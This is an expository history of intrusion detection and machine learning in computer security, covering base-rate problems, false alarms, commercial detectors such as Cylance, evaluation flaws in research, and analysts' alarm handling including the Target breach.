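Axelsson required roughly half of all alarms to be true. Nobody had tested how many false alarms operators would tolerate in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who supervise automated machinery in places such as nuclear power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false. He therefore considered his requirement lenient.

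It is unclear how well this evidence about plant operators applies to security officers. A plant operator may have to respond immediately, and an unnecessary response can be costly, whereas a security officer can often read the alarms later, as the NADIR team at Los Alamos did each week. Heberlein's example of a department that accepts 999 false alarms for each real one was hypothetical, but it is not absurd if each alarm takes a few seconds to dismiss.

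Much of the disagreement is about whether officers respond to the share of alarms that are false or to the number of false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, Axelsson's officer would have about 11 alarms a day, of which one or two would be real. A conscientious officer could investigate all of them, but Axelsson believed the officer would learn to ignore every alarm because most were false. If he was wrong, the required false alarm rate could be ten times higher, at least at a small site. At a site a hundred times larger, the same rates would produce more than 1,000 alarms a day, and the number alone would be a problem.

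Researchers continued to see false alarms as the main weakness of anomaly detection. In *Bayesian Event Classification for Intrusion Detection*, Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues attributed them to the difficulty of building robust models of acceptable behaviour.

### Measures that include the base rate

A ROC curve leaves out the base rate, and in its usual form it also hardly shows the part that matters. Heberlein pointed out that when attacks are very rare, only a thin strip at the left edge of the graph is relevant. Axelsson had to cut off his horizontal axis at a false alarm rate of 5% for the weaker systems and 0.01% for the stronger ones to make the differences visible.

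One alternative is to compare detectors by expected cost. At Axelsson's site, the looser of the two Safeguard thresholds raises about 1,200 more alarms and catches 0.6 more intrusions a day than the stricter one. Assuming that checking an alarm always prevents the damage, the looser threshold is worthwhile only if a missed intrusion costs more than about 2,000 times as much as a check. A bank and a university department could therefore reasonably choose different settings for the same program. The method is hard to apply because few organisations know what a typical intrusion would cost them.

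Information theory provides a measure that needs no costs. It starts from the uncertainty about whether a given event is an intrusion, which depends only on the base rate, and asks what share of it the detector removes:

share removed = (uncertainty before − average uncertainty after) ÷ uncertainty before

Uncertainty here means entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions an ideal questioner would need to settle the matter. Scores range from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a perfect detector. At Axelsson's base rate, a detector that meets his requirement scores about 60%. With Safeguard's figures, NIDES scores about 24% at the looser threshold and 22% at the stricter one.

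This single number allows a fair comparison between detectors that trade detections against false alarms in different ways, as long as the events and the base rate are the same. But the two Safeguard settings score almost the same, although one would give the officer about 100 false alarms a day and the other 1,300.

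## Signature products and unused machine learning, 2000 to 2010

By 2000 companies were selling intrusion detectors to banks, telephone companies and government offices. Most of these products relied on signatures, and they too raised more alarms than staff could check. Over the next ten years researchers published many detectors that learned from data, but few organisations installed one.

### The products and their sellers

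The US Air Force paid for a review of the market by the CERT Coordination Center, a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The review, *State of the Practice of Intrusion Detection Technologies* (Allen, Christie and colleagues, 2000), describes several products, including Cisco's NetRanger and RealSecure from Internet Security Systems.

NetRanger placed sensors at strategic points on a network. Each sensor read the headers and contents of packets and could link related packets to recognise attacks that took several steps. It could also cut off a suspicious session, and it sent alarms to a central console that showed each machine's state in green, yellow or red. RealSecure worked similarly but added a program that read a computer's own logs, which helped show whether an attack had succeeded. Snort, a free program that Martin Roesch presented in 1999, matched packets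 against signatures that anyone could read and change.

NetRanger's sensors ran a rule-based expert system, which would have counted as AI in the 1980s. Its rules described known attacks rather than a site's normal traffic. But one commercial product of the time, CMDS, built statistical profiles of each user's logins, programs and files, much as IDES had done.

An industry paper quoted by Allen and colleagues promised that detectors would let non-experts manage security and spare staff from searching the internet for news of the latest attacks. Some specialists expected less. Marcus Ranum, the founder of a company that sold a detector, thought buyers could expect a product to catch common attacks reasonably promptly. Gene Spafford of Purdue University warned that any system able to detect intrusions would also raise false alarms, and that someone who knew the site would have to sort through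 them. Sellers' literature almost never gave the frequency of false alarms or missed attacks.

Sales of intrusion detection products still grew. In a 1999 survey of 2,700 managers and security professionals, 37% used them, up from 29% a year earlier. Every company that used one had discovered intruders, which a consultant called proof that the products worked. This is weak evidence, because a detector that raised an alarm at everything would also find intruders at every site that had any. Allen and colleagues suspected that many managers bought a detector because similar organisations had one and because it would help them show in court that they had taken due care.

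The CERT team installed RealSecure, NetRanger and two other tools on its own network. It did not measure false alarm rates, but it learned why alarms took so long to check. The commercial products did not show enough of the packets behind an alarm or explain why a signature had matched. When a console reported an attack on a web server, the operator had to search the server's logs to see whether anything had happened. Signatures also covered software that a site might not have, such as Unix programs on a network of Windows machines. Such an alarm may be correct, since someone may have tried the attack, but it requires no action from the operator.

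The team would not let any of the products block traffic automatically because it did not trust them to tell intrusions from false alarms. The tools were more useful for monitoring the network. One evening a service failed on several machines at once, and the system logs did not explain why. Using traffic recorded by Shadow, a free tool, the team traced the crashes to output from software on some remote computers. The cause was a fault rather than an attack. Shadow's designers had left out alerts because they had found the false alarms of other systems distracting.

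### A few causes behind most alarms

Klaus Julisch, a researcher at IBM in Switzerland, had a large set of alarms from detectors in daily use, which most academics lacked. One of IBM's service divisions had asked for help because its detectors overloaded operators with thousands of alarms a day. At one minute each, 3,000 alarms would take an operator 50 hours.

Julisch proposed in *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency* that staff look for the root cause of alarms instead of judging them one at a time. Suppose a computer's faulty network software splits every message into fragments, and a signature treats fragments as suspicious. The detector will then raise an alarm each time this computer sends anything, perhaps for months, and repairing the computer will stop all of these alarms.

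Julisch's program helped people find the causes of alarms by grouping similar ones under a general description. It might replace individual addresses with "web server" and exact times with "weekday" until one line described hundreds of alarms. An analyst then had to work out what had caused them. Julisch proved that finding the best grouping is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, so the program looked for a good grouping instead.

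In *Clustering intrusion detection alarms to support root cause analysis* (2003), Julisch reported that a few dozen persistent root causes generally accounted for over 90% of a detector's alarms. Al-Mamory and Zhang found in *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering* that most such causes are not attacks.

This result makes the volume of alarms look more manageable. Axelsson's arithmetic gives the number of false alarms but not how often they repeat. If staff can remove the causes of 90% of 3,000 daily alarms, 300 remain, although the detector is no better than before. But if 1 in 1,000 of the original alarms was real, and all those removed were false, only about 1 in 100 of the remaining alarms is real. Some causes also lie outside the site's control. Staff can only filter out those alarms, and the filter may also hide a real attack that matches it.

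Julisch and Dacier (2002) mined old alarms to learn how to handle future ones, and found in experiments on real data that this made alarm handling more efficient. Here learning from data helped sort the output of conventional detectors, a more modest task than detecting attacks.

### Gartner's verdict

In a May 2003 talk that Stanford eCorner published as *Identifying Opportunities* (2003), John Thompson, head of the security company Symantec, called intrusion detection the next big opportunity. He said its market was a tenth the size of the antivirus market and that the first products had been very hard to deploy and manage. Customers now wanted intrusion prevention systems, which sit in the path of traffic and block whatever they classify as hostile.

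Less than three weeks later, on 11 June, the research firm Gartner advised companies not to spend money on either kind of product. Its analyst Richard Stiennon called intrusion detection systems "a market failure", and the firm expected them to be obsolete by 2005. According to Bekker (2003), in *Gartner*, the firm had four complaints:

- false alarms and missed attacks;
- the burden of constant monitoring;
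- the work of responding to incidents;
- the inability to monitor traffic faster than 600 megabits per second.

Gartner said intrusion detection systems did not add the layer of security that their sellers had promised, according to CRN's *Intrusion-Detection Systems Earn Failing Grades*. Stiennon also questioned the value of learning about a break-in after it had happened, ITBusiness.ca reported. Gartner recommended good firewalls instead. A firewall controls which connections may enter or leave a network, and Gartner expected firewalls to start inspecting the contents of traffic and blocking attacks themselves.

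Sellers were angry. Andre Yee, the chief executive of NFR Security, jokingly predicted in response that industry analysts would disappear by 2005 because of their "excessive false positives". He also argued that customers needed both detection and prevention. Yee had a product to defend, but so did some people who agreed with Gartner. A manager at Network Associates, which had recently bought two firms to extend its range into prevention, also expected prevention to replace detection.

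False alarms were the weak point in Gartner's advice. A detector's false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, but the same mistake by a firewall or prevention system cuts off a legitimate customer. A Symantec manager told SC Magazine that large banks worried about accidentally blocking "a million dollar second of processing." NFR planned to score each threat, block known threats with high scores, and leave unfamiliar activity to an analyst. This would reduce the risk, but analysts would still have to judge the doubtful cases, which was the work Gartner wanted to eliminate.

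Gartner softened its position within three months. TaoSecurity (2003), a security blog, quoted Gartner's new advice to keep detecting intrusions but not to buy stand-alone network detectors. Gartner now expected most large companies to detect intrusions with their firewalls by 2006. Chuvakin (2003), in *new tome in Gartner vs IDS saga*, noticed that Gartner had dropped its complaint about network speed. A year after the original verdict, Stiennon told SC Magazine that he had expected critics to call it late, because the trend seemed so obvious to him. Meanwhile, Walder (2004), in *Snort is a "niche player"*, was showing audiences the prediction next to an older one from Gartner, that simple terminals would replace personal computers by 2001.

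Intrusion detection systems did not become obsolete in 2005. Gartner still published a buyer's guide to them in 2019. *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Lawson and Watts, 2019) reported that firewalls were taking over the function at the edge of the network, but that dedicated systems still detected attacks best. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko et al., 2023) described signature-based systems as still central to network defence. Gartner was therefore partly right about where the function would move, but wrong about how soon and wrong that the dedicated product would disappear.

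Machine learning played little part in this dispute. Symantec's ManHunt flagged anomalies, but Gartner proposed inspecting traffic faster in a different device, and most of Gartner's critics promised better tuning or closer integration.

### Nine doubtful assumptions

Researchers continued to build anomaly detectors, increasingly for networks. Denning had designed her 1987 model around users of a single computer. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) asked whether the model's premise held for internet traffic. They identified nine assumptions in the research and collected evidence against each.

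| Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Attacks are anomalous | Intruders can make an attack resemble normal activity |
| Attacks are rare | Scans for weak points are a large part of internet traffic |
| Anomalous activity is malicious | Faulty routers, sudden crowds of visitors and odd software also cause anomalies |
| Attack-free training data exist | Live traffic contains scans and worms, and removing them takes a lot of work |
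| Simulated data are representative | The Lincoln Laboratory data differ from real traffic in known ways |
| Network traffic is static | Traffic changes constantly, and few papers explain how to retrain a detector |
| False alarm rates above 1% are acceptable | Even 1% can mean thousands of alarms a day |
| "Malicious" means the same everywhere | A military site may forbid file sharing that a university considers normal |
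| Administrators can interpret anomalies | They are already busy with patches, firewalls, users and known threats |

Axelsson assumed two intrusions in 100,000 events, but scans can be far more common. On a single day, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, making about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. This is compatible with Axelsson's assumption because most scans come to nothing. A site that counts scans as attacks has a high base rate and could have excellent precision, but its officer would learn little from the alarms. Axelsson's base-rate problem remains for a site that cares only about break-ins, and the scans add to the suspicious traffic in which it must find them.

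Gates and Taylor also cite a 2005 study whose method could recognise eight classes of anomaly in network traffic, only four of them potentially malicious. The others included equipment failures and very large transfers between two machines. Another system they reviewed detected 99.9% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 14%, but its developers had not made clear whether the 14% was a percentage of packets, sessions or something else.

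They recommended that researchers choose particular malicious activities and work out how each would appear in the data, instead of treating every anomaly as suspect. They also wanted detectors to classify anomalies so that administrators could decide which to examine first. For testing, they wanted the research community to share a set of real traffic, update it every year and gradually label it. They asked researchers to reconsider which malicious behaviour was worth reporting, and suggested it might be time to detect legitimate traffic and analyse the rest.

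Gates and Taylor called their article a provocative discussion, and they did not test a detector. They exaggerated when they wrote that nobody had tried to answer Denning's open questions in 19 years, since the DARPA evaluations and Axelsson's work had addressed them. But they gave specific reasons why a detector that did well in a paper might fail on a real network.

### Many papers, few deployments

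In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had succeeded in so many other fields but not in intrusion detection. They cited a 2009 survey that listed dozens of papers on detecting network intrusions, using eleven kinds of technique, from neural networks to clustering. In practice, however, people used Snort, and they found "hardly any" machine-learning detectors in operation.

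Sommer and Paxson did not count installations, but their judgment carries some weight because both worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Paxson had developed Bro, a network monitor in daily use. Security Boulevard's *Network Anomaly Detection Track Record in Real Life* (2018) contains a similar opinion, that no true anomaly-based network detector had ever succeeded commercially or in operation, apart from minor successes such as detecting port scans.

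In "Outside the Closed World" (2010), Sommer and Paxson argued that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks at which machine learning does well. Those tasks involve finding similarities to familiar examples, as when an online shop recommends products that the same people tend to buy, or a program reads printed letters after seeing many examples of each. An anomaly detector has examples of normal traffic but few or none of the attacks it is meant to find, so it must treat everything unlike its examples as suspect. This is the "closed world" assumption of the title, and it works only if the model of normal activity is very precise or mistakes do little harm. Machine learning is therefore better suited to finding variants of known attacks than to finding new ones, although people chose anomaly detection mainly in the hope of finding new attacks.

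Mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in some other uses of machine learning. Lecture slides from Stanford that draw on Sommer and Paxson's article compare it with product recommendation and character recognition. A poor recommendation does a shop little harm, and a reader can easily correct a misread letter. But a false intrusion alarm takes an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do any amount of damage.

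| | Product recommendation | Spam filtering | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | Low, a lost sale | Low, spam in the inbox | High, arbitrary damage |
| Cost of a false alarm | Low, the customer keeps shopping | High, a lost message | High, wasted analyst time |
| Training examples | Labelled | Labelled | Mostly unlabelled |
| What the user needs | A classification | A classification | A classification and an explanation |

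Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between finding an anomaly and knowing what it means for the operator, a problem Heberlein had also described. In an example from the Stanford slides, a user fails to log in 10,000 times. Someone may be guessing the password, or the user may have changed it and forgotten to update a script. The right response also depends on the site's own rules, which the detector does not learn from traffic.

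Network traffic also varies too much for a stable idea of normal. Sommer and Paxson showed 1989 measurements from an office network in which the number of packets fluctuated in much the same way whether researchers counted them every hundredth of a second or every 100 seconds, so averaging over longer periods did not even out the bursts. A threshold tight enough to catch a small attack will often flag an ordinary burst.

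Evaluation is difficult because organisations rarely share traffic that contains private data, and removing that data can also remove what a detector needs. Developers of translation software could use the European Union's public documents to train and test their systems, but the best-known public intrusion data were the flawed datasets from 1998 and 1999. Attackers can also mislead a detector, as Denning had conceded, but Sommer and Paxson considered this a smaller problem for many sites, because most attackers look for any vulnerable computer and have little reason to study one site's detector.

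### Why spam filters worked

Spam filtering is the most useful comparison with intrusion detection because it is also a security task with opponents who adapt. Spammers misspelled words and disguised their messages to get past filters, yet filters that learned from examples became a standard part of e-mail. Adversaries alone therefore can't explain why learned intrusion detectors failed.

A simple learning filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted mail. If a word is 20 times as common in spam, finding it in a message multiplies the odds of spam by 20, by the same rule that applies to intrusion alarms. The filter combines the evidence from many words and marks the message as spam if the odds pass a threshold. Treating words as independent makes the odds too extreme, but the filter still classifies a message correctly if the odds fall on the right side of the threshold.

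Spam is also common. If half of all messages are spam, and a filter catches 99% of the spam and wrongly flags 1% of wanted mail, about 99% of the messages it flags will be spam. With the same two rates at Axelsson's small site, about 1 alarm in 500 would be real.

Errors are also easier to manage in spam filtering. Losing an important message is more serious than letting a little spam through, so a designer can raise the threshold for flagging mail and accept more misses. If such a filter catches only 90% of spam and wrongly flags 0.1% of wanted mail, someone who receives 50 spam and 50 wanted messages a day will see five of the spam messages and lose a wanted one about every 20 days. The filter can put flagged mail in a separate folder, where the user can quickly spot mistakes. An intrusion detector has less room to raise its threshold because a single missed attack may do serious damage.

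Users also correct the filter constantly. Each time someone marks a message as spam or moves one out of the spam folder, the filter gains a labelled example, often within hours of a new kind of spam appearing. Security staff get far less feedback. According to the Stanford slides, the median time between a breach and its discovery was 300 to more than 400 days, and outsiders discovered 61% of attacks. A detector that misses an attack may keep treating similar activity as normal for a year.

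### Sommer and Paxson's advice

Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for intrusion detection, but advised researchers to begin with a threat model, which specifies the kind of network, the skill of the likely attackers, the damage a missed attack would cause and how much evasion matters. A university and a company may therefore need different detectors.

They also advised choosing a narrow set of attacks before choosing a technique, and explaining why the measured features should reveal those attacks. The bad example in the Stanford slides is a detector that looks for packets with unusual frequencies of byte values, though nobody has established that attacks differ from harmless traffic in this way. The good example is a detector that examines the input visitors send to web applications. It measures length and the mix of characters, because many attacks of this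 kind need unusually long input or particular symbols. The attacks share these traits but differ too much in detail for a signature to catch them all.

"Outside the Closed World" (2010) recommended classifying known types of activity where possible, instead of searching for outliers, to reduce the harm from errors. A detector can also combine measurements over longer periods, for example by comparing one Monday morning with others. This gives a steadier picture of normal activity but makes brief or small attacks harder to see. Further processing can remove some false alarms, and each remaining alarm should include information that helps the analyst check it quickly.

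Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to test detectors on real traffic from large networks and to examine individual errors as well as totals. They argued that researchers should be able to explain what a detector can and cannot find, and why, and that the strongest test is whether network operators find it useful in their daily work. They also suggested using machine learning to discover which features distinguish an attack, then building an ordinary detector around those features. The finished product might then contain no machine learning.

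## Learned detectors as commercial products, 2012 to 2026

Machine learning caught on in antivirus software sooner than in network monitoring. Sommer and Paxson had argued that intrusion detectors lack examples of the attacks they are supposed to find, but antivirus companies collect many malicious files and can label them. From about 2012, new companies trained classifiers on such collections and sold them as "next-generation antivirus", a replacement for signatures. Other developers used machine learning to rank alarms for security staff, who still had to decide which ones were real.

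### Judging a file before it runs

Traditional antivirus software uses signatures to detect malware (malicious software), so the vendor must obtain a sample and then send every customer an update. A learned classifier instead measures features of a file, such as its structure and text, and scores it based on what it learned from earlier files. If the score passes a threshold, the product blocks the file before it can run. A classifier may therefore stop malware that nobody has analysed yet.

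Files suit this method better than network traffic does. A file is an obvious unit of analysis, and an analyst who doubts how the classifier labeled one can usually take it apart and find out what it does. The developer can then add the corrected example to the training data, much as users' corrections train a spam filter.

### What Cylance promised

Cylance, a Californian company, was one of the best-known sellers of learned detectors. Announcing a partnership with In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, Cylance (2016) said its artificial intelligence analysed "the DNA of files" and kept over 99% of advanced threats and malware from running. It did not say how it had measured this figure or how many harmless files the product blocked.

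That same month two testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas, compared Cylance's product with one from Kaspersky, an established antivirus company. They paid for the test themselves. Two resellers failed to get them a Cylance licence before a third party gave them access. AV-Comparatives' *Product Comparative Test* (2016) complains that many newer vendors seemed to avoid tests so they could keep attracting customers with "unproven marketing claims".

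Cylance blocked 92% of 110 live threats from the internet, and Kaspersky blocked 98%. Cylance missed about nine threats, while a product that stopped 99% would have missed about one. The laboratories also tried 40 exploits, and Cylance protected the computer in 29 cases and Kaspersky in 39. Their scores on this test were lower, at 63% and 94%, because a product lost a point if hostile code ran briefly before the product stopped the attack.

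A year later Cylance announced much better results from AV-TEST, a German laboratory. It reported that its product had stopped more than 97% of malware samples, while five older products averaged 42% and the best of them reached 67%. AV-TEST's chief technology officer said that the technology backed up the company's marketing claims. AV-TEST used new malware and, in some scenarios, denied the products an internet connection or recent updates. Those conditions favour a classifier that works by itself over products that rely on fresh signatures. AV-TEST also tested for false positives, but Cylance's announcement gives no figure for them.

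Bitdefender, a competitor with an interest in the outcome, commissioned the third comparison, AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Endpoint Protection Test* (2018), and chose the other eight products. For one part, the laboratory froze every product's malware definitions, disconnected the computers from the internet, and tested the products on 1,000 malicious files that first appeared in the following week and on 1,000 clean files.

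| Product | New malware blocked | False alarms in 1,000 clean files | Malicious web and e-mail cases blocked | False alarms in 300 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 99.9% | 8 | 100% | 4 |
| Cylance | 99.5% | 9 | 99.7% | 12 |
| Kaspersky | 97.5% | 0 | 99.7% | 0 |
| CrowdStrike | 97.1% | 0 | 97.1% | 0 |
| Symantec | 95.5% | 0 | 99.7% | 7 |
| Sophos | 89.0% | 0 | 100% | 3 |
| McAfee | 84.8% | 0 | 95.2% | 4 |
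| Carbon Black | 83.3% | 0 | 91.9% | 1 |
| SentinelOne | 81.0% | 0 | 84.2% | 1 |

Cylance's claim of more than 99% detection held up in this test, which a competitor had paid for, but Cylance also raised the most false alarms in both parts. It missed only five of the 1,000 new malicious files, while Kaspersky missed 25 but blocked no clean files. If one in every 1,000 new files at a company is malicious, then with a detection rate of 99.5% and a false alarm rate of 0.9%, about one in ten of the files Cylance blocks would be malware. Cylance might therefore suit a company that can easily release wrongly blocked files better than one whose staff depend on unusual software.

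In another part of the test, Cylance stopped 24 of 25 attacks, most of them launched through scripts, which are small programs that other software runs. But its default settings blocked all scripts, including 25 harmless ones from Microsoft, so AV-Comparatives left the result out of its comparison.

AV-TEST's *Cylance Protect* lists protection scores that fell from 5.5 out of 6 in December 2015 to 4 in April 2020 and 3 in October 2020. The laboratory changes its malware samples between tests and competing products improve, so the scores alone can't show whether the classifier got worse or the test got harder.

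### Who chooses the test files

Cylance argued that most independent tests favoured established companies, because their products already had signatures for the malware that the laboratories used. It encouraged customers to run their own tests and supplied files for them. According to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, one customer's engineer tried 48 such files in 2017. Cylance's product flagged all of them, while competing products missed some. The engineer then found that some of the files were harmless, and further checks showed that seven were.

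A Cylance vice president said that the company altered known malware so that other products would not recognise it, and that this sometimes left the file harmless. Competitors accused Cylance of rigging the comparison, but the head of NSS Labs, a testing company, defended the approach and blamed poor execution.

SecurityWeek calculated a false positive rate of just over 14.5%, but that figure is the share of alarms that were false, seven out of 48. Precision was therefore about 85%. The actual false positive rate on this small sample was 100%, because the product flagged all seven harmless files. Cylance had picked the sample, so neither figure predicts how the product would behave on ordinary files.

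In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found a way to make Cylance's model accept most of the malicious files they tried. Cylance issued a patch within days. The CERT Coordination Center (2019) doubted that the patch would prevent every similar bypass, and advised developers of security products to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

BlackBerry bought Cylance for $1.4 billion in 2018. It later agreed to sell it to the security company Arctic Wolf for $160 million in cash and about 5.5 million shares, according to TechTarget's *Blackberry sells Cylance to Arctic Wolf for $160M*. Many things besides the quality of Cylance's detection could explain the fall in price.

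### Where learning became standard

Learned classifiers stayed in use after the claim that they would replace everything else had faded. According to SecurityWeek, the older antivirus companies were also using machine learning by 2017. Sophos had offered customers a deep-learning malware detector since early that year, at first as a trial version. Machine learning became an ordinary part of security products in malware detection and spam filtering.

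There is better evidence for the adoption of learned detectors than for how much they contribute to protection. Laboratories test whole products, which also block web addresses, match signatures and watch how programs behave, so their results do not isolate the learned detector's effect. In the 2018 test, the newer companies finished at both ends of the table. Sophos, with its deep-learning detector switched on, stopped 89% of the new malware offline, and Symantec, an older company, stopped 95.5%. A buyer could not have predicted the ranking from how heavily each company advertised AI.

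Machine learning was much less visible in the tools security staff use to detect intrusions. A survey published in 2022 found that 18 of 20 practitioners used intrusion detection systems, but only two reported using tools based on machine learning. The sample was small, and some of the others may have used products with a learned component without knowing it.

### Why research results looked better

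Academic studies of malware classifiers reported even higher scores than the vendors. Many of them give an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues asked whether published scores of up to 0.99 meant that researchers had solved the detection of malicious Android apps. They argued that two faults in the experiments had inflated the results, built a tool that avoids both, and used it to re-examine three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

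One fault is an unrealistic proportion of malware in the test set. Researchers often want many malicious examples, so they may test on a set that is half malware, although most apps that users encounter are harmless. The table shows how results change with the proportion of malware for a classifier with a fixed detection rate of 99% and a fixed false alarm rate of 1%.

| Share of malware in the test | Precision | F1 |
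|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.17 |

This is Axelsson's base-rate problem again, hidden inside a single score.

The other fault is training a classifier on files newer than some of those used to test it. This happens when researchers divide their files at random into a training set and a test set, as they commonly do. Malware authors often release many variants of one program. If a new family appears in June, a random division puts some variants in each set, and the classifier recognises the test files because it has seen other variants in training. A real product in May would have seen none of them. A similar problem arises if the malicious apps come from one year and the harmless ones from another, since the classifier may learn to tell the years apart.

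Pendlebury and colleagues required every training file to be older than every test file, and measured how performance declined as the test files became newer. They also evaluated ways to slow the decline, including active learning, in which people label the files expected to improve the classifier most and the developer retrains it. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the paper, showed that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

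Cylance advertised in 2017 that its product needed no back-end updates, but after the Skylight finding it described its models as "living models" that require periodic retraining. The 2018 laboratory test used malware from a single week after the freeze, so it could not show how the products would perform after a year without updates.

Such faults were common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), which a leading security conference published in 2022, examined 30 papers from top conferences over the previous ten years. It covered work on malware, software flaws and the analysis of compiled programs, and found widespread errors in design, implementation and evaluation. Its experiments showed that a single error could produce unrealistic performance and lead researchers to misunderstand the problem they were studying. All 30 papers had passed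 peer review, so a published detection rate deserves some caution even when no vendor is involved.

### AI2 and the analyst's feedback

An intrusion detector has no large store of labelled attacks, so researchers at MIT and the company PatternEx tried to obtain labels from the people who check its alarms. Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, in *AI 2*, described the system in 2016. It computes 24 measures of each user's behaviour over a day, such as the number of successful logins or of places the user has logged in from. It then works in a daily cycle:

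1. Three statistical methods score how unusual each user is, and the system averages the results.
2. A second model, trained on the analyst's earlier verdicts, scores how much each user resembles known attackers.
3. The system shows the analyst a fixed number of users, half from the top of each list.
4. The analyst marks each one as normal or as a type of attack, and the system retrains both models for the next day.

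On the first day the system has no verdicts, so it can only look for unusual behaviour. As verdicts accumulate, it learns which kinds of unusual behaviour are hostile.

The researchers tested AI2 on three months of logs, 3.6 billion lines, from an online platform with hundreds of thousands of daily users. They could link 318 reported attacks in the logs to a user. In their headline figures, AI2 detected 86.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 4.4% when the analyst checked 200 cases a day, while the search for unusual behaviour alone detected 7.9%. Both detection rates come from the twelfth and last week, but the article also gives weekly rates, which allow a fuller comparison.

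| Period and daily cases | Unusual behaviour alone | AI2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 weeks, 100 cases a day | 42 of 318 (13%) | 143 of 318 (45%) |
| All 12 weeks, 200 cases a day | 71 of 318 (22%) | 190 of 318 (60%) |
| Last week, 200 cases a day | 3 of 38 (8%) | 33 of 38 (87%) |

The analyst's feedback clearly helped. AI2 found 13% of attacks in the first week and more than 60% in every week from the seventh. But the last week was AI2's best and one of the older method's worst, so the more typical gain is about threefold. The AI2 paper reports an average improvement of 3.41 times at 100 cases a day. Its claim of five times fewer false positives also comes from the last week, when the older method found 73.7% of attacks with 1,000 cases a day and AI2 found more with 200.

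The analyst would still have spent most of their time on harmless users. In the last week, 33 of about 1,400 cases were attacks, or roughly one in 42. At 15 minutes a case, 200 cases take 50 hours, a day's work for six or seven people.

The 4.4% false alarm rate apparently refers to some group much smaller than the platform's daily users. If nearly 200 false alarms a day make up 4.4% of the harmless cases, there were only about 4,500 harmless cases a day. Measured against 200,000 users, the same alarms would give a rate of about 0.1%.

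The test has other limits. Veeramachaneni and colleagues describe the 12 weeks as a simulation, so the result does not show how quickly or accurately real analysts would label 200 cases a day. They also assumed that some attacks went unreported, and these appear in the data as legitimate activity. The three types of attack they describe are fraud, such as the use of stolen accounts and credit cards, which may leave clearer patterns than a break-in.

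### The Target breach

A correct alarm helps only if someone acts on it. In late 2013 thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal information of up to 70 million customers from Target, a US retail chain. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press coverage and expert analyses.

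The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of the chain's payment terminals. That day they installed software to carry the stolen data out of the network, and they updated it on 2 and 3 December. A detection product from FireEye reportedly raised an urgent alert at each installation. Target's Symantec antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The thieves began moving the data out on 2 December, but Target's executives testified that they did not know of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

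Target had paid $1.6 million for the FireEye product. Target's monitoring team in India passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), a summary of an investigation by Bloomberg Businessweek. The product could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that function off. The head of security at another FireEye customer said this was not unusual, because security teams want to make the final decision themselves.

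Businessweek suggested that the staff did not trust the system. That is plausible, but the public accounts do not include how many other urgent alerts the team received in those weeks. The staff were careless if there were only a few, but if there were hundreds a day, nearly all of them false, they behaved much as Axelsson had predicted. The decision to switch off automatic deletion involved the same tradeoff that large banks had faced with intrusion prevention systems.

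### False alarms and benign triggers

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) opens with the Target case. The researchers studied how analysts decide which alarms to believe in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. Central software collects logs and alerts from many tools and combines them into alarms for an analyst to check. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners, then interviewed 21 people from seven centres.

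In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Eighteen said that a person must take part in detecting and analysing events. Nine received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some at large organisations received more than 100,000, with fewer than 20 analysts to handle them. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in 200.

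The article's title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of the alarms in his centre were false positives but said the team still had to look at them. The researchers found that others used "false positive" to mean two different things. A false alarm occurs when no security-relevant event has happened. One analyst's customer sold a kind of folding table whose name matched a database command, and every sale set off a signature for database attacks. A benign trigger is an alarm that correctly reports what it was designed to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, some signatures look for outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly run, so analysts can do nothing about these alarms even though they are correct.

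The people interviewed said that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers. If a centre receives 1,000 alarms, of which 10 report attacks, 90 are false and 900 are benign triggers, a vendor who counts every correctly matched condition can claim a precision of 91%. For an analyst looking for attacks, the precision is 1%. Better detection would remove at most the 90 false alarms, because removing the benign triggers requires knowledge of the organisation, such as which old systems it has decided to keep.

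That knowledge is often missing. One centre investigated a flood of unfamiliar traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Outside companies that monitor a customer's network may not see its network diagrams. Some of their analysts also pass doubtful alarms on to the customer because they fear being blamed or fined for missing a real one.

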